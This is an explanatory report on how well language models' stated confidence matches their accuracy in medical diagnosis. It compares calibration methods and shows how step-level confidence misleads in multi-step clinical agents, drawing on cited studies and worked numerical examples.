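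*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten international datasets. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that language models did better than medical students but worse than residents and senior physicians. Liam McCoy, who led the work, says the models often gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to update their conclusions when the patient's information changed. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* also reports that some training methods meant to make models more helpful increased their overconfidence.

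A model could revise its judgement as the experts do and still be poorly calibrated, stating confidences that don't match its accuracy. An agent that asks a patient questions needs both calibration and the ability to revise its judgement, because asking a good question doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer.

The evidence on how models handle the early stages of a case is mixed. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis from complete data but struggled early on, when there was little information. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, and suggests that models may be especially useful early in care. Both results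 concern the quality of the models' reasoning, so neither shows whether their confidence is appropriate when information is scarce.

### What exam questions can't show

An exam question gives the model the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers and is right 90% of the time when the correct diagnosis is on the list. With real patients, it has to make its own list. If the correct diagnosis is missing for one patient in five, the model will be right for only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of patients. If its confidence stays at 90%, it will be 18 percentage points too high, even though the model was perfectly calibrated on the exam.

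Exam writers also choose the mix of cases. They may include a rare disease because it makes a good question, while most clinic patients with the same symptoms have a common one. A change in how common a disease is can spoil a model's calibration, as with the sepsis model that moved to another hospital. And exams don't test whether a model asks for missing information, because the question already contains what the examinee needs.

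Models may also have seen public exam questions during training. Han and colleagues looked for this by comparing accuracy on cases published before and after February 2025. They found no significant difference, but only 22 of the 94 cases were from the later period.

*A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* used data from real patients, which makes a more realistic test than exam questions. The patients had hip impingement, a painful condition in which the bones of the hip joint rub together. GPT-5's confidence was strongly related to its accuracy, while Grok 4's was weakly related. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually reported medium confidence even when it was right, although it had been overconfident on Boie and colleagues' exam questions.

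### How well calibrated are physicians?

A clinical agent can be useful without perfect calibration if the physicians who would otherwise decide are also poorly calibrated. Physicians do misjudge their own accuracy, with consequences similar to those for an agent. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* explains that overconfident physicians may stop considering other diagnoses too early and order fewer tests, while underconfident ones may order unnecessary tests. It cites a review estimating that errors in thinking contribute to about 74% of diagnostic errors in internal medicine.

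Difficult cases seem to be the main problem. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues in which physicians' confidence exceeded their accuracy by more on harder cases. The researchers had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy. The models showed much the same weakness on the ultrasound cases.

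Physicians aren't always overconfident, however. *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons* plotted the probabilities that physicians gave in a survey against the actual frequencies. On average, physicians overestimated probabilities below 60% and underestimated those above it. An agent that underestimated high probabilities in this way would defer too often, whereas GPT-4o's overconfidence on exam questions would make it act too often.

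*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that, in research on the general population, most people are somewhat overconfident but can detect their errors. In the terms used for agents, people seem to have imperfect calibration but useful discrimination. Many of the older models had neither good calibration nor useful discrimination.

Warnings don't appear to help people much either. The dermatology study cites an older review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

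None of this evidence includes an ECE for people answering medical questions to compare with GPT-5's 0.063. *ConfidenceBench* offers the closest comparison. Its human tester had a better ECE than any of the models, but on general questions. In Han and colleagues' data, users of the ultrasound website, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were more accurate, but the website's statistics didn't include users' confidence.

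Evidence about physicians has some of the same limitations as evidence about models. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* notes that researchers have mostly measured clinicians' confidence with written cases, simulations, or questionnaires after the consultation. A fair comparison would require physicians and models to assess the same patients with the same information and state their confidence before learning the outcome. Han and colleagues recommend studies that record human readers' confidence alongside the models'.

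## Which calibration methods apply, and what does each assume?

A developer can correct a model's overconfidence without replacing the model. The method that takes the least work adjusts the confidence the model reports and leaves the model itself unchanged. Other methods compare several models, give a set of possible answers instead of one, look for a better signal than the model's stated confidence, or retrain the model. Most of these methods learn from cases with known answers, so they work best when the agent's future patients resemble those cases.

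### Correcting confidence after training

When a model chooses between options, it computes a score for each one and converts the scores to probabilities. With two options, only the difference between the scores, z, matters:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature T, before converting the scores to probabilities. If there are two possible answers and their scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring answer has a probability of 98% without scaling. Setting T to 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%. The developer tests different values of T on labelled cases that the model didn't see in training and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. The penalty for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

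Dividing all the scores by the same number, the temperature, leaves their order unchanged, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. But with more than two options, the correction can change which patients' diagnoses look most certain. Suppose one patient's leading diagnosis has a probability of 91%, with the rest split evenly between two alternatives, and another's has 90%, with the rest on a single alternative. At a temperature of 2, the first drops to 69% and the second only to 75%.

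Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number. It starts from the log-odds of the original confidence, which is the z in the formula above, and computes

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

With two options, temperature scaling is the special case where b is zero. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports fitted values of a = 0.25 and b = −0.45 for decisions with many options. These values lower a confidence of 99.9% (log-odds 6.9) to 78% (log-odds 1.28), and a confidence of 60% to 41%.

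Platt scaling's extra number, b, is useful when a disease is more or less common than it was in the training data. In the earlier sepsis example, a prediction of 50% had to fall to 32% at a hospital where sepsis was half as common. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because the log-odds of 50% are zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.75 corrects this and every other prediction exactly.

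*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests of 11 small models on two tasks. Many stated near-certain confidence in answers that were right about as often as random guesses. On school science questions, Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262, but no temperature can lower a stated confidence below one half. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.030.

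Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It assumes only that higher confidence should never mean lower accuracy, and looks for the non-decreasing steps that best fit the labelled cases. Where neighbouring groups are in the wrong order, it pools them:

| Original confidence | Right answers | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 8 of 10 | 70% |
| 80% | 6 of 10 | 70% |
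| 90% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The two middle groups had 14 right answers out of 20, so both become 70%, and an agent can no longer set a threshold between them. In the study of small models, isotonic regression reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one, which would make it impossible for a deferral threshold to distinguish between cases. The researchers therefore chose Platt scaling for their deferral experiments, although the two methods had similar ECEs. Isotonic regression also fits chance patterns in small samples. If the three most confident cases all happen to be right, it sets their confidence to 100%.

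No calibration method is best in every setting. In *When to Act* (2026), a study of robots that predict what a person intends to do, isotonic regression had the lowest ECE, at 0.039, compared with 0.071 for temperature scaling and 0.085 for Platt scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites earlier work in which temperature scaling matched or outperformed more complex methods.

None of those comparisons used patients, but the two measurements of GPT-4o on medical exam questions show how a correction can make calibration worse. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found average confidence of 91% and accuracy of 78%. If every answer had the average confidence, a temperature of 1.83 would correct this overconfidence. With a different prompt and different questions, Omar and colleagues found the same model underconfident, at 63% confidence and 74% accuracy. The same temperature would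 lower that 63% to 57% and widen the gap from 11 percentage points to 17. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) states that a correction should remain reliable only on new data of the same kind. For a clinical agent, that includes having the same prompt, model version and mix of patients.

### Comparing several models

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains separately, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The ensemble's confidence is the average of their probabilities. The spread of those probabilities also indicates how much of the uncertainty is epistemic:

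epistemic uncertainty = H(average p) − average of H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits. This is the disagreement term from the earlier renewal example, which was 0.53 bits for two models at 0.9 and 0.1 and zero for two models at 0.5.

Training several large models is expensive. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. The developer leaves it on after training, runs the same patient through the network M times, and averages the results. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines it with temperature scaling:

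p = (1/M) × Σ softmax(z_m / T)

Here z_m is the set of scores from run m, and softmax converts scores to probabilities for any number of options. Raising the temperature can reveal disagreement that extreme confidence hides. If two runs give score differences of 6 and 3, the probabilities are 99.8% and 95.3%, which look nearly the same. At a temperature of 3, they become 88% and 73%.

The disagreement term measures only whether the models differ, not why. In the study of unnecessary tests, one commercial model recommended them in less than 10% of disputed scenarios and another in 80%. Treating these rates as probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 for the same patient gives 0.40 bits of epistemic uncertainty. But the scenarios were disputed because guidelines conflicted and symptoms were ambiguous, and no blood test could settle which guideline to follow.

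A greater danger is that the models agree when they shouldn't. Suppose a developer trains five models on adult records and an agent uses them for a child. If all five give a confidence of 95%, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is nearly zero, even though none was trained on children's records. Ensembles and dropout both assume that models' predictions diverge where training data are sparse, but models with the same data and design may not diverge. Lin and colleagues add that the usual split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often assumes that cases are independent and drawn from the same distribution. An agent's successive observations of one patient don't meet either condition.

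Evidential learning tries to get the same information from a single run of a single network. Li and Zhou (2026), in *ClinNet*, applied it to knee X-rays, which radiologists grade from 0 to 4 for osteoarthritis. The network outputs an estimated grade and three more numbers, ν, α and β, which describe how uncertain that estimate is:

variance from noise = β / (α − 1)

variance from lack of evidence = β / (ν × (α − 1))

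If β is 0.3 and α is 2, the noise variance is 0.3. The variance from lack of evidence is 0.1 when ν is 3 and 0.6 when ν is 0.5. The higher value would be a reason to send the image to a radiologist. Training includes a penalty for assigning strong evidence without support.

ClinNet gave the right grade for 76.8% of images. Li and Zhou report that its uncertainty estimates also flagged unfamiliar images and possible misdiagnoses. However, the network learns to estimate its evidence from familiar X-rays, so ν is not guaranteed to be low for an unfamiliar one. A developer would have to test the network with images from other hospitals and of other joints.

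### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses that contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. This share is the coverage. The usual procedure starts with labelled calibration cases that the model didn't see in training. For each case, the developer computes how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. The developer then sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the k-th one as a cut-off, where

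k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

With 99 calibration cases, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for each new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives pneumonia 55%, a blood clot in the lung 25% and heart failure 12%, the set contains pneumonia and the clot. An agent could act when the set contains only one diagnosis, and otherwise look for a test that distinguishes between the diagnoses in the set.

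The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 calibration patients, meaning that all 100 could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, which most statistical methods require.

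The 90% is an average over patients. If 900 patients have common diseases and 100 have rare ones, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the first group (855 patients) and only 45% of the second (45 patients), which is still 900 of 1,000. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage can easily be 87% or 93%, depending on which patients the sample includes.

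Average coverage can mislead a developer who lets an agent act alone whenever the prediction set contains only one diagnosis. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, and it is right for 510 of them. The other 400 get larger sets, which contain the right diagnosis for 390. Coverage is 90%, but the agent is wrong for 15% of the 600 patients it acts on alone.

A developer can improve the procedure by running it separately for each group of patients. The fatty-liver study cites work by Lu and colleagues, who used this approach to maintain coverage across demographic groups when classifying skin images. Each group needs its own calibration cases. If a group has fewer than nine, k exceeds the number of cases, so the prediction set must include every diagnosis to keep the 90% guarantee. As with multicalibration, the developer can protect only groups that the records identify.

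Exchangeability is the first assumption to fail. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) developed models of chronic kidney disease on one public dataset and tested them on MIMIC, a database of US hospital records. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients, but they did so for only 22% to 25% of the MIMIC patients. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, so an agent that acted on single answers would have acted on nearly everyone and been wrong for about three quarters of them.

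The kidney study suggests using a fall in coverage as an immediate alarm that a model no longer suits its patients. That is a good use of the method, but the alarm may come late because a hospital can't compute coverage until it knows the right answers. For a chronic disease, that could take months.

Good coverage in testing does little to ensure good coverage once the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed several prediction tasks through the changes that the COVID-19 pandemic caused. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% in validation, but from 12% to 100% later. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't show which models would fail. An adaptive method that keeps adjusting the cut-off restored average coverage, which even sets listing every diagnosis would achieve, but the sets became much less informative.

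Other repairs replace exchangeability with a different assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one, and achieved better coverage than the standard method on general exam questions. Using it for patients would require calibration cases similar to the new patient and a way to measure that similarity. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of known groups. Its guarantee depends on a second, well-calibrated model that estimates which group each case belongs to.

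### Signals from a language model

These methods all start from a probability or score, and a language model offers several candidates. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The simplest measure is their average:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) / L

Averaging token probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in long medical terms. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The first token had a very low probability, but the later ones followed almost automatically, so the average was 0.754. If the five probabilities were 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the average would be 0.76, while their product, which is the model's probability for the whole phrase, would be 0.13. However, the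 product penalises diseases with long names.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Counting exact wording overstates the disagreement. If ten answers consist of four "heart attack", four "myocardial infarction" and two "pulmonary embolism", the entropy is 1.52 bits. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × log₂ P(meaning)

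The first two phrases mean the same thing, so the answers form groups of eight and two, and the entropy drops to 0.72 bits. Agreement still reflects only how often this model gives an answer. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but flu is so common in training texts that the model may answer flu nearly every time.

Verbalised confidence requires only one answer and no access to the model's probabilities. In a related method, the developer asks the model several times whether its answer is true and uses the share of "true" responses as the confidence score.

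A probe looks inside the model instead. The developer records the network's internal activations, a list of numbers h, for many answers whose correctness is known, and fits a small classifier:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

A probe estimates confidence from a model's activations, which may contain information that the model's words don't express. But it needs an open model and labelled answers. It can also learn shortcuts, such as giving low confidence to every question about a rare disease, which would fail on a different mix of patients.

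In January 2026, Ren and colleagues compared 27 signals of these kinds, excluding probes. They used 171 synthetic consultations (DDXPlus), 231 doctor–patient dialogues (MediTOD) and 181 exam cases with the answer options removed (MedQA). The models diagnosed each case with 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information. The table shows AUROC for the method the researchers selected as the best of each type and for MedConf, their proposed new method.

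| Model and cases | Token probabilities | Agreement | Verbalised confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, synthetic consultations | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1, dialogues | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1, exam cases | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, synthetic consultations | not available | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, dialogues | not available | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
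| GPT-4.1, exam cases | not available | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

On exam cases, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than verbalised confidence did, as Bentegeac and colleagues also found. But verbalised confidence separated them better in the consultations and dialogues. A developer who chose a signal based on exam results could therefore choose the wrong one for an agent that talks to patients.

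MedConf checks whether there is enough information about the patient to support the diagnosis. Suppose a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. MedConf retrieves 15 passages about appendicitis from medical sources and has the model turn them into a list of expected findings, each with a level of importance. The model then marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient said, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The fever fits, but more decisive findings are missing, so the confidence is only 30. The agent can use the missing findings to decide what to ask next.

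The researchers then tested four signals in an agent that questioned simulated patients until its confidence passed a threshold:

| Signal | Average length of consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 utterances | 24% |
| Agreement between answers | 18.0 utterances | 30% |
| Verbalised confidence | 25.0 utterances | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 utterances | 36% |

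MedConf matched the accuracy of verbalised confidence with consultations that were about 30% shorter. Token probability became high too early, so the agent stopped asking after a few questions. Consultation length also depends on the threshold for each signal, and a higher threshold would have made the token-based agent ask more questions. Even the best agents were wrong almost two thirds of the time.

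The study reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between MedConf's confidence and its accuracy across the six levels of information. It describes the scores as well calibrated but didn't measure calibration error. A model with confidences of 90%, 92% and 94% and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would have a perfect correlation and still be badly overconfident. MedConf's scores might still need Platt scaling before a developer could set a threshold in terms of risk.

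MedConf's confidence was also steadier when the researchers repeated one or two exchanges in different words without adding information. The typical variation for one patient was 12% of the average confidence, compared with 48% for verbalised confidence. Repetition is a mild test, however. MedConf compares symptoms with a textbook list, so a passage retrieved for the wrong disease, or a patient with two diseases at once, could disrupt it more.

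Follow-up questions can improve verbalised confidence too. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested four small models on 1,179 questions about medical images. They warned each model that it would be punished for confident mistakes, and challenged its answer or asked for an explanation. A second language model then read the exchange and set a new confidence.

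| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Molmo | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about 40% on average, but the AUROCs stayed close to chance. The new confidences were closer to the models' overall accuracy but not much better at identifying mistakes, so they would still be poor guides to deferral. Du and colleagues didn't compare their method with temperature or Platt scaling, which might have reduced the ECE as much with far less computation. The warning about punishment did little by itself, and it raised the average ECE of three of the four models. Warnings have also failed to reduce overconfidence in people.

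### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers often reward a model during training only for correct answers. This gives it no reason to report doubt, since the reward is the same at any confidence. A proper scoring rule changes that. One possible reward gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, while reporting 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. The model does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest estimate of its chances.

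A model trained with a scoring rule can still become overconfident if training continues for too long. A large network can memorise its training cases, and once it gets them all right, it scores best by reporting 100% confidence every time. Its confidence may stay high on new patients even though its accuracy falls. The developer therefore has to monitor calibration during training on cases kept out of the training set.

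In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical image model with the logarithmic penalty, a proper scoring rule that is also used to fit a temperature. The prompt lists the possible answers, each followed by a marker. A small added network reads the model's internal activations at the markers and gives a probability for each answer, so the model doesn't write its decision as text. Tang and Chen compared this model with a version they trained on the same images to write its answers.

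| Task | ECE, written answers | ECE, direct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Detecting findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating measurements | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Accuracy was about the same, except that the text version was better at counting cells. The improvement in calibration is large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the text version. It doesn't produce a probability for each option, so Tang and Chen reconstructed them from its token probabilities. For cell counts, the reconstructed top choice was wrong in every case, although the counts the model wrote were fairly accurate. The 0.42 therefore reflects the reconstruction more than the model. The new version also had an extra trained component and more training signals per image. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images,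 so the new version's calibration at another hospital is unknown.

Another approach is to teach a model to justify its confidence. In *From Answers to Arguments* (April 2026), Zhan, Tan and colleagues adapted the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory that a good argument includes evidence, a link from the evidence to the claim, rebuttals, and a statement of how certain the claim is. They trained small language models first to extract the facts of a case and list possible diagnoses, then to defend the leading diagnosis and argue against the others, and finally to give a diagnosis with low, medium or high confidence. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training examples, and another AI model selected the best ones.

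The researchers tested confidence by running a three-billion-parameter model five times on each of 50 cases. They compared it with a version of the same model trained on the same final examples in a single stage.

| Confidence | Single stage: answers | Single stage: accuracy | Three stages: answers | Three stages: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 28.5% | 111 | 14.3% |
| Medium | 101 | 33.4% | 96 | 43.8% |
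| High | 67 | 35.2% | 43 | 82.2% |

Confident errors fell from 17.4% of all answers to 3.1%. The model expressed high confidence less often, but that alone would have reduced them only to about 11%. The rest of the drop came from the model choosing better when to be confident. Treating the accuracies as shares of right answers gives an AUROC of about 0.53 for single-stage training and 0.77 for three-stage training, so the confidence went from nearly useless to moderately informative.

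The 250 answers come from only 50 cases, and the 43 confident ones could come from as few as nine. The accuracies are also averages of partial credit from an AI judge, so 82.2% isn't the share of diagnoses that were exactly right. In a separate test, three clinicians gave the model 3.7 out of 5 for how appropriately it expressed certainty. A version rewarded only for correct diagnoses got 3.2. This supports the main result, but the clinicians didn't rate the single-stage model.

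"High" also isn't a probability. A developer could assign each level its measured accuracy, such as 82% for "high", but would need to check those figures on new cases. The researchers tested the model's diagnoses on a second collection of clinical cases, and it still did well compared with the other methods, but they didn't measure its confidence there.

### Choosing a method

A developer can combine these methods, for example by using MedConf to check for missing information, Platt scaling to turn MedConf's score into a probability, and conformal prediction to monitor later results. The choice depends partly on access to the model. A company that rents a closed model can usually recalibrate the model's stated confidence, but can't train a probe or apply dropout.

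| Method | Access needed | Kind of uncertainty captured | Behaviour under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Option scores or stated confidence, and labelled cases | Rescales the total without separating its sources | Needs refitting, and can't correct for a change in how common a disease is |
| Platt scaling | Any confidence, and labelled cases | Same as temperature scaling | Can correct for a change in how common a disease is, after refitting on local cases |
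| Isotonic regression | Any confidence, and many labelled cases | Same as temperature scaling | Needs refitting, which is unreliable with few local cases |
| Ensemble | Several trained models | Separates epistemic from aleatoric | Disagreement may rise, but models with the same gaps can agree and be wrong |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A model the developer can run with dropout on | Approximates the same separation | Same risk as an ensemble |
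| Evidential learning | Training a network | Estimates both kinds in one run | May flag unfamiliar cases, without a guarantee |
| Conformal prediction | Any score, and labelled cases | Total, shown by the size of the set | Loses its guarantee; coverage fell to 22–25% in the kidney study |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for each token | Mostly uncertainty about the next word | Usefulness varied widely between types of medical case |
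| Verbalised confidence | Text only | Unclear mixture | Sensitive to the prompt and to irrelevant text |
| Agreement and semantic entropy | Repeated answers | Spread of one model's answers | Can stay confident in a common diagnosis when the patient has a rare one |
| Probe of internal states | Internal activations, and labelled answers | Likelihood of error, without separating its causes | Needs retraining if it has learned shortcuts |
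| MedConf | Text and a medical library | Epistemic, from missing information about the patient | Steadier with repeated information; untested at new hospitals |
| Training with a scoring rule or in stages | Model weights and many training cases | Total, without separating its sources | Not measured in either study |

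## What changes when an agent takes many steps and uses tools?

Before changing a patient's dose of lisinopril, a clinical agent might read the record, interpret a kidney test and choose the new dose. Suppose it gets each step right for 90% of patients and always reports 90% confidence, so it is calibrated at every step. If its errors are independent, it gets all three steps right for about 73% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

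The errors may not be independent. Suppose an agent takes three steps for each of 1,000 patients, and each step goes wrong for 100 of them. If every step fails for the same 100 patients, perhaps because their records are incomplete, the agent gets everything right for the other 900. If each step fails for a different 100 patients, it gets everything right for only 700. The step confidences are the same either way, so they aren't enough to tell whether the agent gets everything right for 70% of patients, 90%, or the 73% expected if errors are independent.

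### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated whole

Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to prove that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole task. An agent takes two steps, and a single flip of a fair coin decides both outcomes. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 50% per step is calibrated, and multiplying gives 25% for the whole task. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

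For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the answer depends on the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when they are independent and 85.5% of the time when their successes have a correlation of 0.5. With more steps, a developer can still multiply success rates, but each rate has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose the agent reads the record correctly for 90% of patients, interprets the test correctly for 95% of those, and chooses the right dose for 98% of the patients for whom both earlier steps were right. The chance that all three steps are right is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. To estimate these rates, the developer needs cases in which somebody has checked every step. This is harder for long tasks because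 few runs reach the later steps without an error.

Multiplying the confidences of individual steps gives too low an estimate for the whole chain when mistakes tend to occur together, and too high an estimate when the steps are overconfident. Lin and colleagues measured both effects on chains of four maths or trivia questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition with measurably correlated errors, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.468 and correlation by only 0.048.

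Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. The researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors by then, but 62% had none. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

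This algebra assumes that nobody repairs a failed step. Real agents can repeat a query or change their plan, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose. If a final check corrected half of the failed cases, an agent with three independent steps would succeed for 86% of patients instead of 73%.

Repairing an error doesn't always save the task. In the household runs that contained an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the error about 60% of the time, but only 8% to 10% of these runs succeeded. The agents had used up too many of their 50 permitted steps. Their average confidence in the first wrong action was about 85%. A clinical agent may face a harder limit than a step count, since it can withdraw a draft prescription but can't undo a dose the patient has already taken.

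### Checking confidence during a run

An evaluator can avoid combining steps by asking the agent, at several checkpoints, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose pairing each forecast with the final outcome and computing an ECE over all the pairs, which they call trajectory-checkpoint ECE. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Evaluators need to judge only the final outcome of each run, not the individual steps.

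Pooling results from different checkpoints can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent handles 200 cases, reports 70% confidence at every checkpoint, and eventually gets 150 right. By the second checkpoint only 50 cases are still open, and it will get 25 of those right. The pooled success rate is 175 out of 250, or 70%, so the measured error is zero. Yet the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the 50 open cases, the only ones where a clinician could still step in.

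For this reason, Lin and colleagues also report stated confidence minus actual success at each stage. They tested agents on the household tasks and on 300 general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, which the agents answered with a search tool in at most six steps. None of these traces was clinical. Positive values in the table mean overconfidence.

| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
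|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. One likely reason is that easy tasks finish early, so an agent becomes overconfident if its forecast doesn't fall as a run continues. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

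The researchers then found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. In the household tasks, the step number had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77, while stated confidence had 0.53 with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.29 with Llama. An AUROC of 0.29 means that Llama usually reported more confidence in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On the questions, Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did but was much worse calibrated. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were too uncertain to show which predictor was better.

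Recalibration didn't solve the problem either. Isotonic regression on the pooled checkpoints reduced Qwen2.5-32B's error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its overconfidence late in runs almost unchanged. With Llama, it reduced the error to almost zero by giving nearly every checkpoint the same confidence score, so the score no longer distinguished good runs from bad ones.

Most of these models are small or old, and Gemini was tested only on the short task, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in a current clinical agent. The comparison with the step number is easy for any developer to repeat on clinical cases.

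### Estimating confidence from the whole run

Asking the agent is not the only way to get a forecast. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduce Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens throughout a run. The software summarises them in 48 numbers, or features, of four kinds:

| Kind of feature | What it measures | Possible warning sign in a medication review |
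|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | How token probabilities rise or fall during the run | Confidence drops sharply after the agent opens the lab results |
| Stability within a step | How much they vary while the model writes one action | The model hesitates over the name of a drug |
| Position | Their values at the first and last steps | The final recommendation has low probability |
| Structure | The number of steps and tokens | The run is much longer than usual |

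A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success, using the same formula as Platt scaling but with 48 inputs instead of one. The developer fits a weight for each feature on completed runs with known outcomes. These runs are expensive to collect, so the method penalizes large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. One version of the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving fewer features. The table shows results for that version.

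| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, final-step token probability with temperature scaling | ECE, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (simple facts) | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
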